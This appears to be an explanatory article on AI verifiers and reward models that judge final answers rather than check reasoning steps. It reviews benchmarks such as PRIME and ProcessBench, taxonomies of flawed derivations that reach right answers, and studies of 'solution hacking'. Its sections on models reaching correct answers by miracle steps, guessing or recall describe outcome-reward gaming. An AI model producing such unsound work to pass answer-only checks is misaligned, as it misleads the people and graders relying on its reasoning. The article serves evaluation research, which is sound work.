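# Verifiers that judge answers instead of checking reasoning steps

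## Judging an answer and checking a derivation

A verifier is a model or program that decides whether a given solution to a problem is correct. In research on language models, the problem usually comes from mathematics or science, and another language model writes the candidate solution. This consists of a derivation, meaning the steps that lead from the problem to a result, followed by a final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats "verifier" as another name for a reward model, which is a function that takes the problem, the reasoning steps and sometimes further context, and returns a score.

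In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores each one, and the system returns the solution with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, so training makes the model more likely to write solutions that score highly. Verifiers also filter machine-written training data and grade benchmark runs.

These uses differ in whether the verifier has a reference answer. In training and grading, someone usually knows the correct final answer already, so the verifier can receive it along with the candidate solution. When a deployed system picks among samples for a new problem, no reference answer exists. Even when there is one, it is typically only a value or a multiple-choice option, so the verifier cannot compare the solution's steps with it.

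That gap matters because a wrong derivation can end in the right answer. This happened in about 17% of the model responses that experts annotated for *PRIME*, a benchmark for verifiers (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) argued that final-answer accuracy is a fairly complete measure where people can quickly validate the answers, but a poor one in education, where students are there to learn the steps. Mathematical proofs are the extreme case because they have no single final answer to compare.

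### Kinds of verifier

The simplest verifier is a program with hand-written rules for deciding whether two answers are equivalent. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs of this type. The answers the programs accepted were almost always correct (precision was above 99%), but the programs rejected 14% of correct responses on average. Such programs easily miss that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle, or that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes". Language models handle this variation better, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares 13 of them, some fine-tuned to recognise equivalent answers and some only prompted to. The precision figure covers only final answers, so a program can score above 99% and still approve every flawed derivation that reaches a correct answer.

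Verifiers that work without a reference answer date back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect based only on its final answer. They then trained a model to predict that label from the problem and the solution. At test time, the system sampled 100 solutions and kept the one the verifier ranked highest. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model.

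A verifier of this type, called an outcome reward model, gives one score to a whole solution and learns to do so from whether final answers were right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an outcome reward as one that evaluates only the final answer. An outcome reward model, however, takes the full derivation as input. Its score may depend on any part of that text, and its definition doesn't specify which features affect the score. Cobbe and colleagues had their verifier make a prediction after every token, and supposed that this encouraged it to judge the reasoning throughout. They also found that a small verifier worked well on the output of a large model, and took this as a sign that verifiers may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics".

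A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of these models with reward models that judge only the final answer. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and every step from there on counted as incorrect. They measured final-answer error and trace error, which is the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. A language model trained only on whether its final answers were right got about as many answers wrong as one trained to imitate human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%). Its trace error was higher, at 19.8% against 11.4%, though both figures have wide ranges because the annotators often disagreed.

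The same paper also reports evidence to the contrary. The outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than "internally computing the final answer". They warned against generalising, partly because wrong steps in problems like these seldom lead to the right answer. Another reason for caution is that their explanation requires solving a problem to be harder than recognising a correct step, and grade-school word problems are no longer hard for current models to solve.

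In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues applied process supervision to harder competition problems. They released PRM800K, a collection of 800,000 human judgements on single steps, and found that training on step labels gave clearly better results than training on outcomes. Human labels are expensive, so later projects looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several projects that derive step labels from outcomes, and takes its own labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically.

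The trained verifiers described so far return only numbers. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained verifiers to write out their reasoning before answering the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over 32 separate rationales. In one of their examples, a customer replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services, two of which cost $10 each before a 20% discount. The candidate solution treats the $10 as the price of both services together, so it charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. A score-only verifier gave this solution 0.999, while the verifier that wrote out its reasoning identified the faulty line and gave it 0.0015. However, the solution's final answer was also wrong ($42 saved instead of $34), so comparing it with the correct answer would also have caught the error.

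An ordinary language model with a suitable prompt and no special training can also act as a verifier. *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists these text-reasoning judges, outcome reward models and process reward models as the three standard families to compare against. A verifier's family name indicates its inputs, its outputs and how it was made, but not how it reaches its verdict.

### Three procedures

Answer matching needs a reference answer. The verifier extracts the final answer from the candidate solution, converts it and the reference answer to a comparable form, and accepts the solution if the two are equal. It uses the derivation only as text to search for the final answer.

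Solve-and-compare needs no reference answer. The verifier solves the problem itself and accepts the candidate's solution if the final answers match. It may do this in visible reasoning or inside the network, where the work leaves no written trace. In effect, this is answer matching against a reference the verifier produced, which adds a source of error. If the verifier solves the problem wrongly, it will reject good solutions and accept any bad solution that contains the same mistake.

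In step checking, the verifier checks whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and rejects the solution at the first step that does not. An audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs a language model to divide the solution into steps, find the earliest flawed one, and mark the reasoning as flawed even if the final answer is correct. Its list of flaws covers random guessing, skipped steps, logical and arithmetic errors, and misused definitions or theorems.

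How bad a step must be to count as wrong is a matter of convention. Uesato and colleagues had their annotators mark only major mistakes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, let theirs ignore minor errors that did not affect the answer. Under PRIME's grading prompt, a process counts as correct unless it contains an inconsistency or an error of logic, calculation or fact, and an answer with no derivation passes. Two step checkers can therefore disagree about a skipped line without either making a mistake.

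A candidate solution's final answer is right or wrong, and its derivation is sound or flawed, which gives four cases. The table shows each procedure's verdicts when it runs without error.

| | Derivation sound | Derivation flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Final answer right** | All three accept | Answer matching and solve-and-compare accept; step checking rejects |
| **Final answer wrong** | Almost empty | All three reject |

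The lower left cell is almost empty because valid steps from a well-posed problem lead to the right answer. If a solver derives 12 but writes 21 as the final answer, the last step is flawed and the solution belongs in the right column. Most of the remaining cases come from faulty data, where a sound solution looks wrong because the reference answer is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain errors that break them. These cases have no bearing on whether a verifier checks steps.

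The choice of procedure changes the verdict in a way that matters only in the upper right cell, where a flawed solution reaches the right answer. A verifier that ignores derivations will therefore get a perfect score on a test set made up only of sound solutions and solutions with wrong answers.

### The circle of radius 2

The PRIME paper gives a very small example of such a solution. The problem asks for the area of a circle with radius 2, and the reference answer is 4π. The candidate solution uses 2πr as the formula for the area, substitutes 2 for r, and concludes that the area is "4pi". But 2πr is the circumference. The area is πr², which also equals 4π here because 2 is the only positive radius at which the two formulas agree. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) categorizes this as "numerical coincidence", where an unsound method happens to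 yield the correct number.

Answer matching extracts "4pi", parses it as 4π, and accepts because it equals the reference answer. Solve-and-compare computes π × 2² = 4π and accepts because the candidate solution gives the same value. Step checking rejects the solution at its first line, which wrongly gives the area of a circle as 2πr. The later substitution and multiplication are correct, but they start from that false formula.

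If the radius changes to 3 and the reasoning stays the same, the candidate's formula gives 2π × 3 = 6π, while the true area is π × 3² = 9π.

| Procedure | Radius 2: candidate answers 4π, area is 4π | Radius 3: candidate answers 6π, area is 9π |
|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Accepts | Rejects, 6π ≠ 9π |
| Solve-and-compare | Accepts | Rejects, 6π ≠ 9π |
| Step checking | Rejects at the formula | Rejects at the formula |

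The mistake is the same for both circles. Step checking finds it in the same place each time, but the other two procedures detect it only when it makes the result wrong, so a rejection at radius 3 is not evidence that a verifier examined the formula.

A rejection at radius 2 is better evidence but not conclusive, as the PRIME example shows. The rule-based program rejected the solution because it failed to match "4pi" with "4π". It was wrong about the answer but right about the solution as a whole, though only by accident, much as the candidate had reached the correct answer by accident. A verdict is weak evidence about the procedure unless it comes with a stated reason or many similar cases support it.

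Process reward models can have the same problem. Liu and colleagues distinguish scores for whether a step is correct from scores for how likely the solution is to reach the right final answer from that step. At radius 2 the false formula gives the right answer, so the second kind of score should be high for that step, even though a step checker would reject it.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

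The term "false positive" has two senses in this literature. Wang and colleagues, in their study of inference scaling, use it for a solution that reaches a correct final answer through flawed reasoning. In ordinary statistical usage, a false positive is a verdict, here the verifier's approval of something it should have rejected. Cobbe and colleagues use the first sense in their main text and the second in their appendix.

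The same appendix contains an example of this confusion. The verifier gave a low score to a solution with a correct final answer but a faulty explanation. The appendix lists this as a "false negative" but also describes the low score as deserved. The score counts as an error only when it is compared with the final answer, because it was correct as a judgment of the derivation.

Rates are just as easy to confuse. Suppose a model produces 100 solutions with correct final answers, 20 of them with flawed derivations, and a verifier approves 15 of those 20. Wang and colleagues define the "false positive rate" as the share of correct-answer solutions with flawed derivations, which here is 20%. This rate describes the model that wrote the solutions and doesn't depend on the verifier. The verifier's own error rate on the flawed solutions is 15 out of 20, or 75%.

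Two terms remove the ambiguity. A right-answer flawed solution, which the PRIME paper calls a "lucky guess", is a candidate solution with a correct final answer and an invalid derivation. A false acceptance is a verifier's approval of a solution it should reject. Either can occur without the other. The radius-2 solution is a right-answer flawed solution, but a verifier that rejects it makes no false acceptance. Approving 6π for the radius-3 circle is a false acceptance, but the solution isn't a right-answer flawed solution because its final answer is wrong.

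## Finding right answers reached by wrong derivations

Testing whether a verifier judges answers instead of checking steps requires solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, because the three procedures agree on every other kind of solution. Answer matching easily finds the solutions with right answers. Someone who knows the subject must then read the derivations to find the flawed ones, and experts often disagree about which those are.

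### Collecting the solutions

The usual method is to sample solutions from a model and have people read the ones that end in the right answer. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. The solutions came from Qwen3-4B-Outcome, a small model they had trained by rewarding right final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed all 680 solutions and drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four people with training in advanced mathematics then read the solutions, sorted the flawed ones using that list, and described any that didn't fit it. They dropped five problems, four of them because they couldn't judge the solutions with confidence.

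Wrong reference answers can spoil this method. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, and found that 16 had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer. In such cases, answer matching keeps solutions that repeat the mistake and rejects sound ones. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a benchmark for process reward models, three annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution. The project dropped any solution in which the annotators found no error but whose answer disagreed with the reference, and discarded about 15% of its material during annotation.

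Flawed derivations may also be rare among right answers. The annotation plan in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 2,400 responses. If a pilot suggests that fewer than 200 of these will be flawed solutions with right answers, annotators will receive extra right-answer solutions that score low on an automatic measure of reasoning quality. Statistical weights then restore the original proportions. This oversampling gives a tester more useful cases for the same reading time, but it favours flaws that the automatic measure can already detect, so part of a test set should come from unfiltered sampling.

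Human readers can also judge a derivation by its answer. Under the same plan, two annotators first read each derivation with the answer masked. They then see the answer and decide whether the derivation leads to it, and a third person settles disagreements. Yeadon and colleagues had the reference answers when they labeled solutions, and they acknowledge that this could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with the right answer.

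### Six ways to reach a right answer wrongly

Mang and colleagues sorted the flaws into six types. For each type, the table gives one of their examples and the number of cases they counted.

| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero; the true solution is x = 2, so no harm results | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes | 22 |
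| Inductive overgeneralization | Finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it is even for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the triangle of maximal area in the problem is indeed equilateral | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Computes x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

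Neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases. In the examples of these errors, the unsupported claim is true, and an extra line or a short proof would complete the derivation. A miracle step or a numerical coincidence is harder to fix because the working does not really support the answer.

A wrong derivation can reach the right answer through a coincidence that is hard to spot. In one of the paper's longer examples, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model counted each of the three moves as a whole round, so it undid only six moves, or two rounds. It still got the right answer, (−7, −1), because any point returns to its starting place after two rounds, and therefore also after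 six. The model never mentioned this. Every coordinate in its working is correct, so a verifier that only rechecks the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

One solution can also contain several types of flaw. Another problem was to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. The model made two wrong guesses, gave the correct pair without deriving it, checked it only for n = 1, and then made a calculation error that didn't affect the result.

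These counts come from one small model, and other models may fail in different proportions. Yeadon and colleagues asked for an error type in a pilot of their physics study but dropped the question because two categories accounted for about three quarters of the labels. The six types are more useful as a checklist for building a varied test set than as an estimate of how often each flaw occurs.

### Where miracle steps get their answers

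A right answer that doesn't come from the derivation must come from something else, so Mang and colleagues tested whether their model could give right answers without a derivation. They had it output only a final answer and collected 64 candidates per problem using beam search, a method for finding a model's most probable outputs. The candidates included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. They included it for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other types of flaw.

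One explanation is recall. The model may have seen the problem and its answer during pretraining, failed to rebuild the derivation, and written the answer from memory. Mang and colleagues give several reasons to prefer this explanation. The competition problems were hard for the model, which succeeded less than 20% of the time in a single attempt even when it wrote out its reasoning. Random guessing can't explain the result, because answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The success rate was similar on OlympiadBench, where an answer can be a formula or a function.

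A model can guess well without having memorized the answer. For one AIME problem with the answer 540, the candidates included 600, 768, 1200, 900, 1080 and 960. A model could produce a list like that by working out roughly what sort of number the answer is likely to be.

The gap between 83% and 63% could also appear without any memorization because of how cases enter the data. A failed derivation counts as a miracle step only if the final answer is right, which happens more often on problems whose answers the model can guess, for whatever reason. The gap may also rest on few problems, since the hand-labelled set contains only 21 miracle-step cases. Mang and colleagues describe the link with memorization as correlational.

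Changing the problems would test more directly whether a model is recalling answers. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) altered the wording or numbers of 20 problems that Minerva, a Google model trained on mathematical text, had solved. Minerva was not clearly more accurate on the original versions, which suggests that it relied little on memorized answers. The same test on miracle-step problems would help to separate recall from good guessing.

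### How common they are

In most published estimates, between 8% and 50% of right answers have flawed derivations. The studies use different problems, models and definitions of a flaw, so their figures can't show a trend over time.

In an early study of the Minerva model, Lewkowycz and colleagues read its answers to 100 questions from MATH, a set of school competition problems, and estimated that 8% of its right answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate was below 5% at the easiest of five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest, though with 20 questions per level, that 30% is at most six solutions. The rate was also about 30% on problems where only one of 256 samples had the right answer.

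In their study of inference scaling, Wang and colleagues found the same two patterns in later models. The share of flawed derivations among right answers rose with the difficulty of the benchmark. It was also higher when a problem counted as solved if any of N samples had the right answer than when a reward model chose one sample. On AIME problems, general-purpose Llama models had higher rates than models specialized in mathematics, and even a specialized model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a general one with 70 billion. Drawing more samples did not remove the problem.

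Annotators working with Mang and colleagues judged the reasoning flawed in 152 of 403 solutions (38%) where Qwen3-4B-Outcome reached the right answer. They also labelled solutions from a sister model trained with a reward for sound reasoning. For the two models together, the share of right answers with flawed reasoning was 14% on MATH, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC (an easier American competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

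*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, were given 146 olympiad-style problems with definite answers. Experts judged the derivations flawed for 59 of the 117 right answers (50%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, all 13 right answers had flawed derivations. In the results table, 57.7% of right answers on OpenMathReasoning, a public training set, had sound reasoning, so 42% had flawed reasoning. The introduction instead gives 57.7% as the share of sampled solutions that contain flaws.

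Wang and colleagues calculated PRIME's rate of 16.98% over a different denominator, all responses to 2,500 science, engineering and mathematics prompts, including responses with wrong answers. The share among right answers must therefore be higher. Their paper does not make clear whether the experts counted before or after the project removed responses that were easy to verify.

Mang and colleagues also tested leading models of 2025 on 32 questions chosen because they provoke right answers with flawed derivations. Qwen3-4B-Outcome had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. GPT-5's derivation was flawed in 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27, Claude 4 Sonnet's in 11 of 26 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. In one geometry problem, all four models overlooked that four points on a line could come in different orders. The results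 show that stronger models can fail in the same way, but they don't estimate how often those models do so on ordinary problems. The count for o4-mini may be too high, because the model wrote so little that annotators had trouble judging its reasoning.

In a 2026 study of newer models, Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

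In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined eleven models on competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam. They counted cases of what they call solution hacking, where a model uses a shortcut, such as a numerical search or a guess, in place of the step that the problem is meant to test. They estimate that this accounts for 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's right answers, 11.0% of Kimi K3's, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's, 23.7% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 44.1% of the much older GPT-4.1's. Across all solutions, right or wrong, the rate was 2.2% on textbook-level problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam.

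Some of these shortcuts are valid derivations. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested the odd numbers nearby until it found six primes with the right product. This proves the answer is correct, because a number has only one factorization into primes. Ren and colleagues class the solution as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a step checker should accept it, and it doesn't belong in a set of flawed solutions with right answers.

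The rates also depend on an automatic judge, a panel of three language models. On 293 solutions labelled by experts, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, but that follows only where hacks are common, as they were in the expert-labelled set (35%). If only 10% of a collection were hacks, a panel with the same error rates would flag about 21% of it.

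No count appears to exist yet for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, and earlier versions are a poor basis for a forecast. On a fixed set of problems, Ren and colleagues found that the hack rate of Claude Opus fell from 50% in version 4.5 to 20% in version 4.7, then rose to 35% in version 4.8. The rates for GPT and Gemini fell with each version they tested. Because the rate on textbook problems is low, a strong model will produce few cases to collect unless the problems are hard for it.

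### What counts as a flaw

Most of the difficulty comes from false steps that the answer doesn't depend on and true steps that the solution doesn't justify. The studies treat these two kinds of step differently.

| Study | False step that doesn't affect the answer | True step without justification |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Flaw | Flaw |
| Mang and colleagues | Flaw | Flaw |
| Wang and colleagues (inference scaling) | Annotators may ignore it if it is minor | Flaw if the solution skips an essential step or relies on an unjustified assumption |
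| Yeadon and colleagues | Flaw | Not a flaw if the claim is plausible |
| Ren and colleagues | Not a flaw in itself | Flaw if this is the step that the problem tests |

The rule about minor errors is hard to apply because no error in a right-answer solution has changed the final answer. In one example from the inference-scaling study, the task is to find the second term of a continued fraction for the cube root of 2. The model correctly reduced this to finding the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1, but gave the sum as 3.31758 instead of about 3.847. The whole-number part is 3 either way. The paper lists this as a flawed solution with a calculation error, but another annotator following the same guide could reasonably call the error minor.

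Researchers also disagree about whether to count errors that a solution later corrects or abandons. Mang and colleagues told their automatic judge not to count them, treating "1+1=3 wait, 1+1=2" as part of the model's thinking. Yeadon and colleagues allow a solution to try an approach and drop it, but they count a false statement made along the way as an error even if the solution never uses it. This question caused the most disagreement in discussions during their pilot.

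Their 24 flawed solutions show how much a rate can depend on which errors count. In eight, the model abandoned the line of reasoning that contained the error or repaired the error before concluding. Seven had a false side remark, and seven had a numerical or algebraic slip that need not change the answer. The argument for the answer itself failed in only two. The rate of flawed solutions among right answers is therefore 16% if every false step counts, 10% without the abandoned and repaired errors, and about 1% if only a failed argument counts.

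One of those two solutions answered a question about fitting a mute to a violin. The question asked, among other things, whether the last quantity in a list, a resonance frequency, would go up or down. The model answered "down" because a different quantity in the list, an amplitude, would decrease. The answer was still right because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency.

How annotators treat unproved steps could matter just as much. If they accepted every true step without asking for a justification, the taxonomy could lose all 73 cases of neglected preconditions, overgeneralization and unverified assumptions, which make up more than half of its total. The 50% rate in the olympiad study comes from the opposite standard, which requires each step to follow from the problem and the earlier steps. Guessing was the main error in about a third of that study's flawed solutions.

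Experts disagree even when they follow the same rules. In the physics pilot, six annotators labelled 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first wrong one. In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared the physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two language models. The two sets of labels agreed on whether there was an error in 79% of solutions. The lead author had to decide the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that reached a right answer through a flawed derivation, so the cases that matter most for testing verifiers were also the most disputed. Other projects provide less evidence about agreement. Ren and colleagues had one expert label each solution, and the PRIME paper reports no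 agreement figure for its 18 experts.

The measured share of flawed solutions changes again when a model replaces the human reader. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on 859 solutions with correct answers. Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 solutions that the annotators judged flawed, and 93 that they considered sound. Those 93 are about a quarter of its flags, although Mang and colleagues describe it as making "very few spurious accusations". The share of flawed solutions is 45% by Gemini's labels and 35% by the annotators'. A model like this is useful for producing a shortlist for people to check.

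Testers can avoid committing to one standard by recording each solution's first false step, any unproved step, and whether the answer depends on either. They can then calculate a rate under each definition from the same labels. For a first test of a verifier, the safest cases are those that every standard counts as flawed, such as the radius-2 circle, where the answer rests entirely on a false formula. A verifier that approves a solution with a missing "x ≠ 0" may only be applying a more lenient standard, but leniency about small gaps doesn't explain approving 2πr as the area of a circle.

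## Measuring whether a verifier rejects flawed derivations

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 candidate solutions, of which 600 have a right answer and a sound derivation, 120 have a right answer and a flawed derivation, and 280 have a wrong answer. A verifier that judges only answers, and never misjudges one, accepts the 720 with right answers and rejects the other 280. Its only errors are the 120 flawed derivations it accepts, so its accuracy is 88%.

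The verifier's F1 score is also high, even though it accepted all 120 flawed derivations that ended in the right answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted solutions that were sound, here 600 of 720, or 83%. Recall is the share of sound solutions that the verifier accepted, here all 600. F1 is therefore 2 × 0.83 × 1 / (0.83 + 1), or about 0.91.

The table compares it with a verifier that checks steps but makes mistakes, and with one that rejects everything.

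| Verifier | Sound solutions accepted | Right-answer flawed solutions rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges only answers | 600 of 600 | 0 of 120 | 280 of 280 | 88.0% | 0.91 |
| Checks steps, imperfectly | 540 of 600 | 84 of 120 | 252 of 280 | 87.6% | 0.90 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 600 | 120 of 120 | 280 of 280 | 40.0% | 0 |

The answer judge scores higher than the step checker on both accuracy and F1, so anyone choosing by either measure would pick the verifier that never catches a flawed derivation. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. If the set contained 20 flawed solutions with correct answers, instead of 120, the answer judge's accuracy would be 98%. Such solutions are rare on easy problems and common on hard ones, so accuracy on one collection poorly predicts accuracy on another.

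### Three rates and their controls

The first three columns don't depend on the mix, and a test should report each separately. The second column shows whether the verifier checks steps. Merging the second and third columns hides the failure again, because the answer judge rejects 280 of the 400 bad solutions, or 70%.

The sound solutions are controls. Without them, a verifier that rejects everything would look like a perfect step checker. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that language models write to check the work of AI agents, found that wrongful rejections were concentrated in programs that rejected every solution. It examined 16 programs that rejected valid work and found that eight had never given a valid example a full pass in their self-tests.

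Language models that judge proofs can miss real errors and also reject valid proofs. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), GPT-5.4 with a direct prompt missed the flawed statements in invalid proofs. It also rejected valid proofs over gaps that didn't exist or notation that mathematicians normally leave unstated. The test included only 11 valid proofs, too few to estimate precisely how often the model rejects them.

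A low rejection rate may also reflect a lenient threshold, which a stricter prompt can change. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had models check scientific claims against evidence, and gave Gemini 3.0 Flash increasingly strict instructions. The stricter prompts made it reject more false claims but also more true ones. Comparing two verifiers by rejection rate alone can therefore favor the one with the stricter default threshold.

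The same study shows that easy test cases can hide a shortcut. In existing benchmarks, a false claim usually contradicts the evidence on its most prominent point, such as a number, so a model that checks only that point scores the same as one that checks the whole claim. In a worked solution, the prominent point is the final answer. When the researchers wrote new false claims in which the prominent point was true and a less obvious one was false, Gemini 3.0 Flash's rejection rate on claims about charts fell from 87.3% to 60.6%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 92.5% to 87.7%.

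The sound solutions used as controls should come from the same problems and models as the flawed solutions. If the sound solutions come from easy problems and the flawed ones from hard problems, a verifier can separate them by difficulty without finding any errors.

Rejection rates measured on small samples are imprecise. If a verifier rejects 84 of 120 flawed solutions, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If it rejects none of the 120, its true rejection rate is probably below 2.5%.

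Describing the rates in words is also safer than calling them "false positive" and "false negative" rates. Besides the two meanings of "false positive" described earlier, researchers disagree about which verdict counts as positive. The study of research-level proofs uses "false positive" for rejecting a valid proof, while other work uses it for accepting an invalid one.

### PRIME

Wang and colleagues designed PRIME, the benchmark that supplied the radius-2 circle example, to separate judgements of the answer from judgements of the whole solution. They started with more than 7 million problems from university textbooks and exams, and used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to remove those without a single checkable answer. They then kept a problem only if at least one of three strong models reached the textbook's answer, and had a range of models write solutions.

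The project then filtered for difficulty by having GPT-OSS-120B judge each solution eight times and keeping only the solutions with split verdicts. Experts gave each remaining solution an outcome label for whether the final answer is right and an overall label for whether the derivation is also sound. The finished benchmark has about 2,530 solutions.

PRIME's filter removes the errors that GPT-OSS-120B caught every time, which makes the benchmark harder than the output a verifier would ordinarily see. It also removes the errors that the model missed every time, so the benchmark omits those that are hardest for that model to catch. Filtering with a different model would have left a different set of errors.

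General-purpose models received the problem, the reference answer and the solution, and gave separate verdicts on the process and the outcome. Their overall verdict was positive only if both of these verdicts were positive. Specialized verifiers ran with their developers' settings.

The table gives results for the eight verifiers that Wang and colleagues also tested on right-answer flawed solutions alone.

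| Verifier | Outcome accuracy | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on right-answer flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 88.68% | 73.29% | 4.66% |
| Tencent-Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 84.84% | 70.87% | 8.86% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 88.17% | 74.28% | 9.09% |
| xVerify-9B-C | 84.92% | 71.98% | 11.89% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.43% | 75.23% | 22.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.77% | 77.32% | 29.37% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.04% | 79.74% | 36.83% |
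| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.99% | 81.64% | 45.92% |

The first four are specialized verifiers. CompassVerifier, xVerify and SCI-Verifier were built to decide whether a final answer is equivalent to a reference answer, and they do that fairly well. They weren't built to check derivations, and their last-column scores show that they shouldn't be used for it. The four general models were explicitly asked to check the process, and even the best of them approved more than half of the flawed derivations.

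GPT-OSS-120B's own score calls for caution because the filter kept only solutions on which that model was inconsistent. Such a filter would produce a score of roughly 50%. The model might do much better or much worse on unfiltered solutions.

The paper doesn't state how many flawed solutions with right answers there are, but all eight percentages fit a total of 429. The subject-by-subject results fit a benchmark of 2,527 solutions, and 429 is 16.98% of that, exactly the rate Wang and colleagues give for such solutions among model responses. The 17% figure therefore probably describes the filtered benchmark, and the rate in ordinary output could be quite different.

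A verifier that judged every final answer perfectly but ignored every derivation would be wrong only on the 429 flawed solutions. Its overall accuracy would be 83%, which is higher than any in the table. GPT-OSS-120B checks some derivations but makes enough other mistakes to score below 83%.

Without the 429 solutions, GPT-OSS-120B is about 89% accurate and CompassVerifier is about 87% accurate. Nearly all of the 8-point gap in their overall accuracy therefore comes from the flawed derivations.

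Some stronger models beat the 83% baseline. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy at 88.56%, followed by GPT-5 at 88.09% and GPT-5.2 at 87.97%, all with extended reasoning on. The paper doesn't report their scores on flawed derivations separately, but overall accuracy sets a lower limit on those scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 289 mistakes. Even if every mistake was approving a flawed solution with a right answer, it rejected about 140 such solutions, or a third of them.

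Extended reasoning seems to help more with derivations than with answers. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's outcome accuracy from 88.05% to 91.81% and its overall accuracy from 76.97% to 85.99%.

### ProcessBench

In PRIME, a verifier gives a verdict on the process as a whole, so it can be correct without finding the error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is stricter, requiring a verifier to give the number of the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct.

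One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The candidate solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the true identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), and gets 28° instead of 152°. The right response is 2, the number of the step with the false identity, counting from 0. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, found the error by trying θ = 30°, for which the two cosines have opposite signs.

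The benchmark has 3,400 solutions from 12 models to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Half of the solutions have right answers. Three experts labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The project dropped any solution on which no three experts agreed, which removed about 30% of those labelled. This makes the labels more reliable but also removes many disputed cases of the kind that occur in practice.

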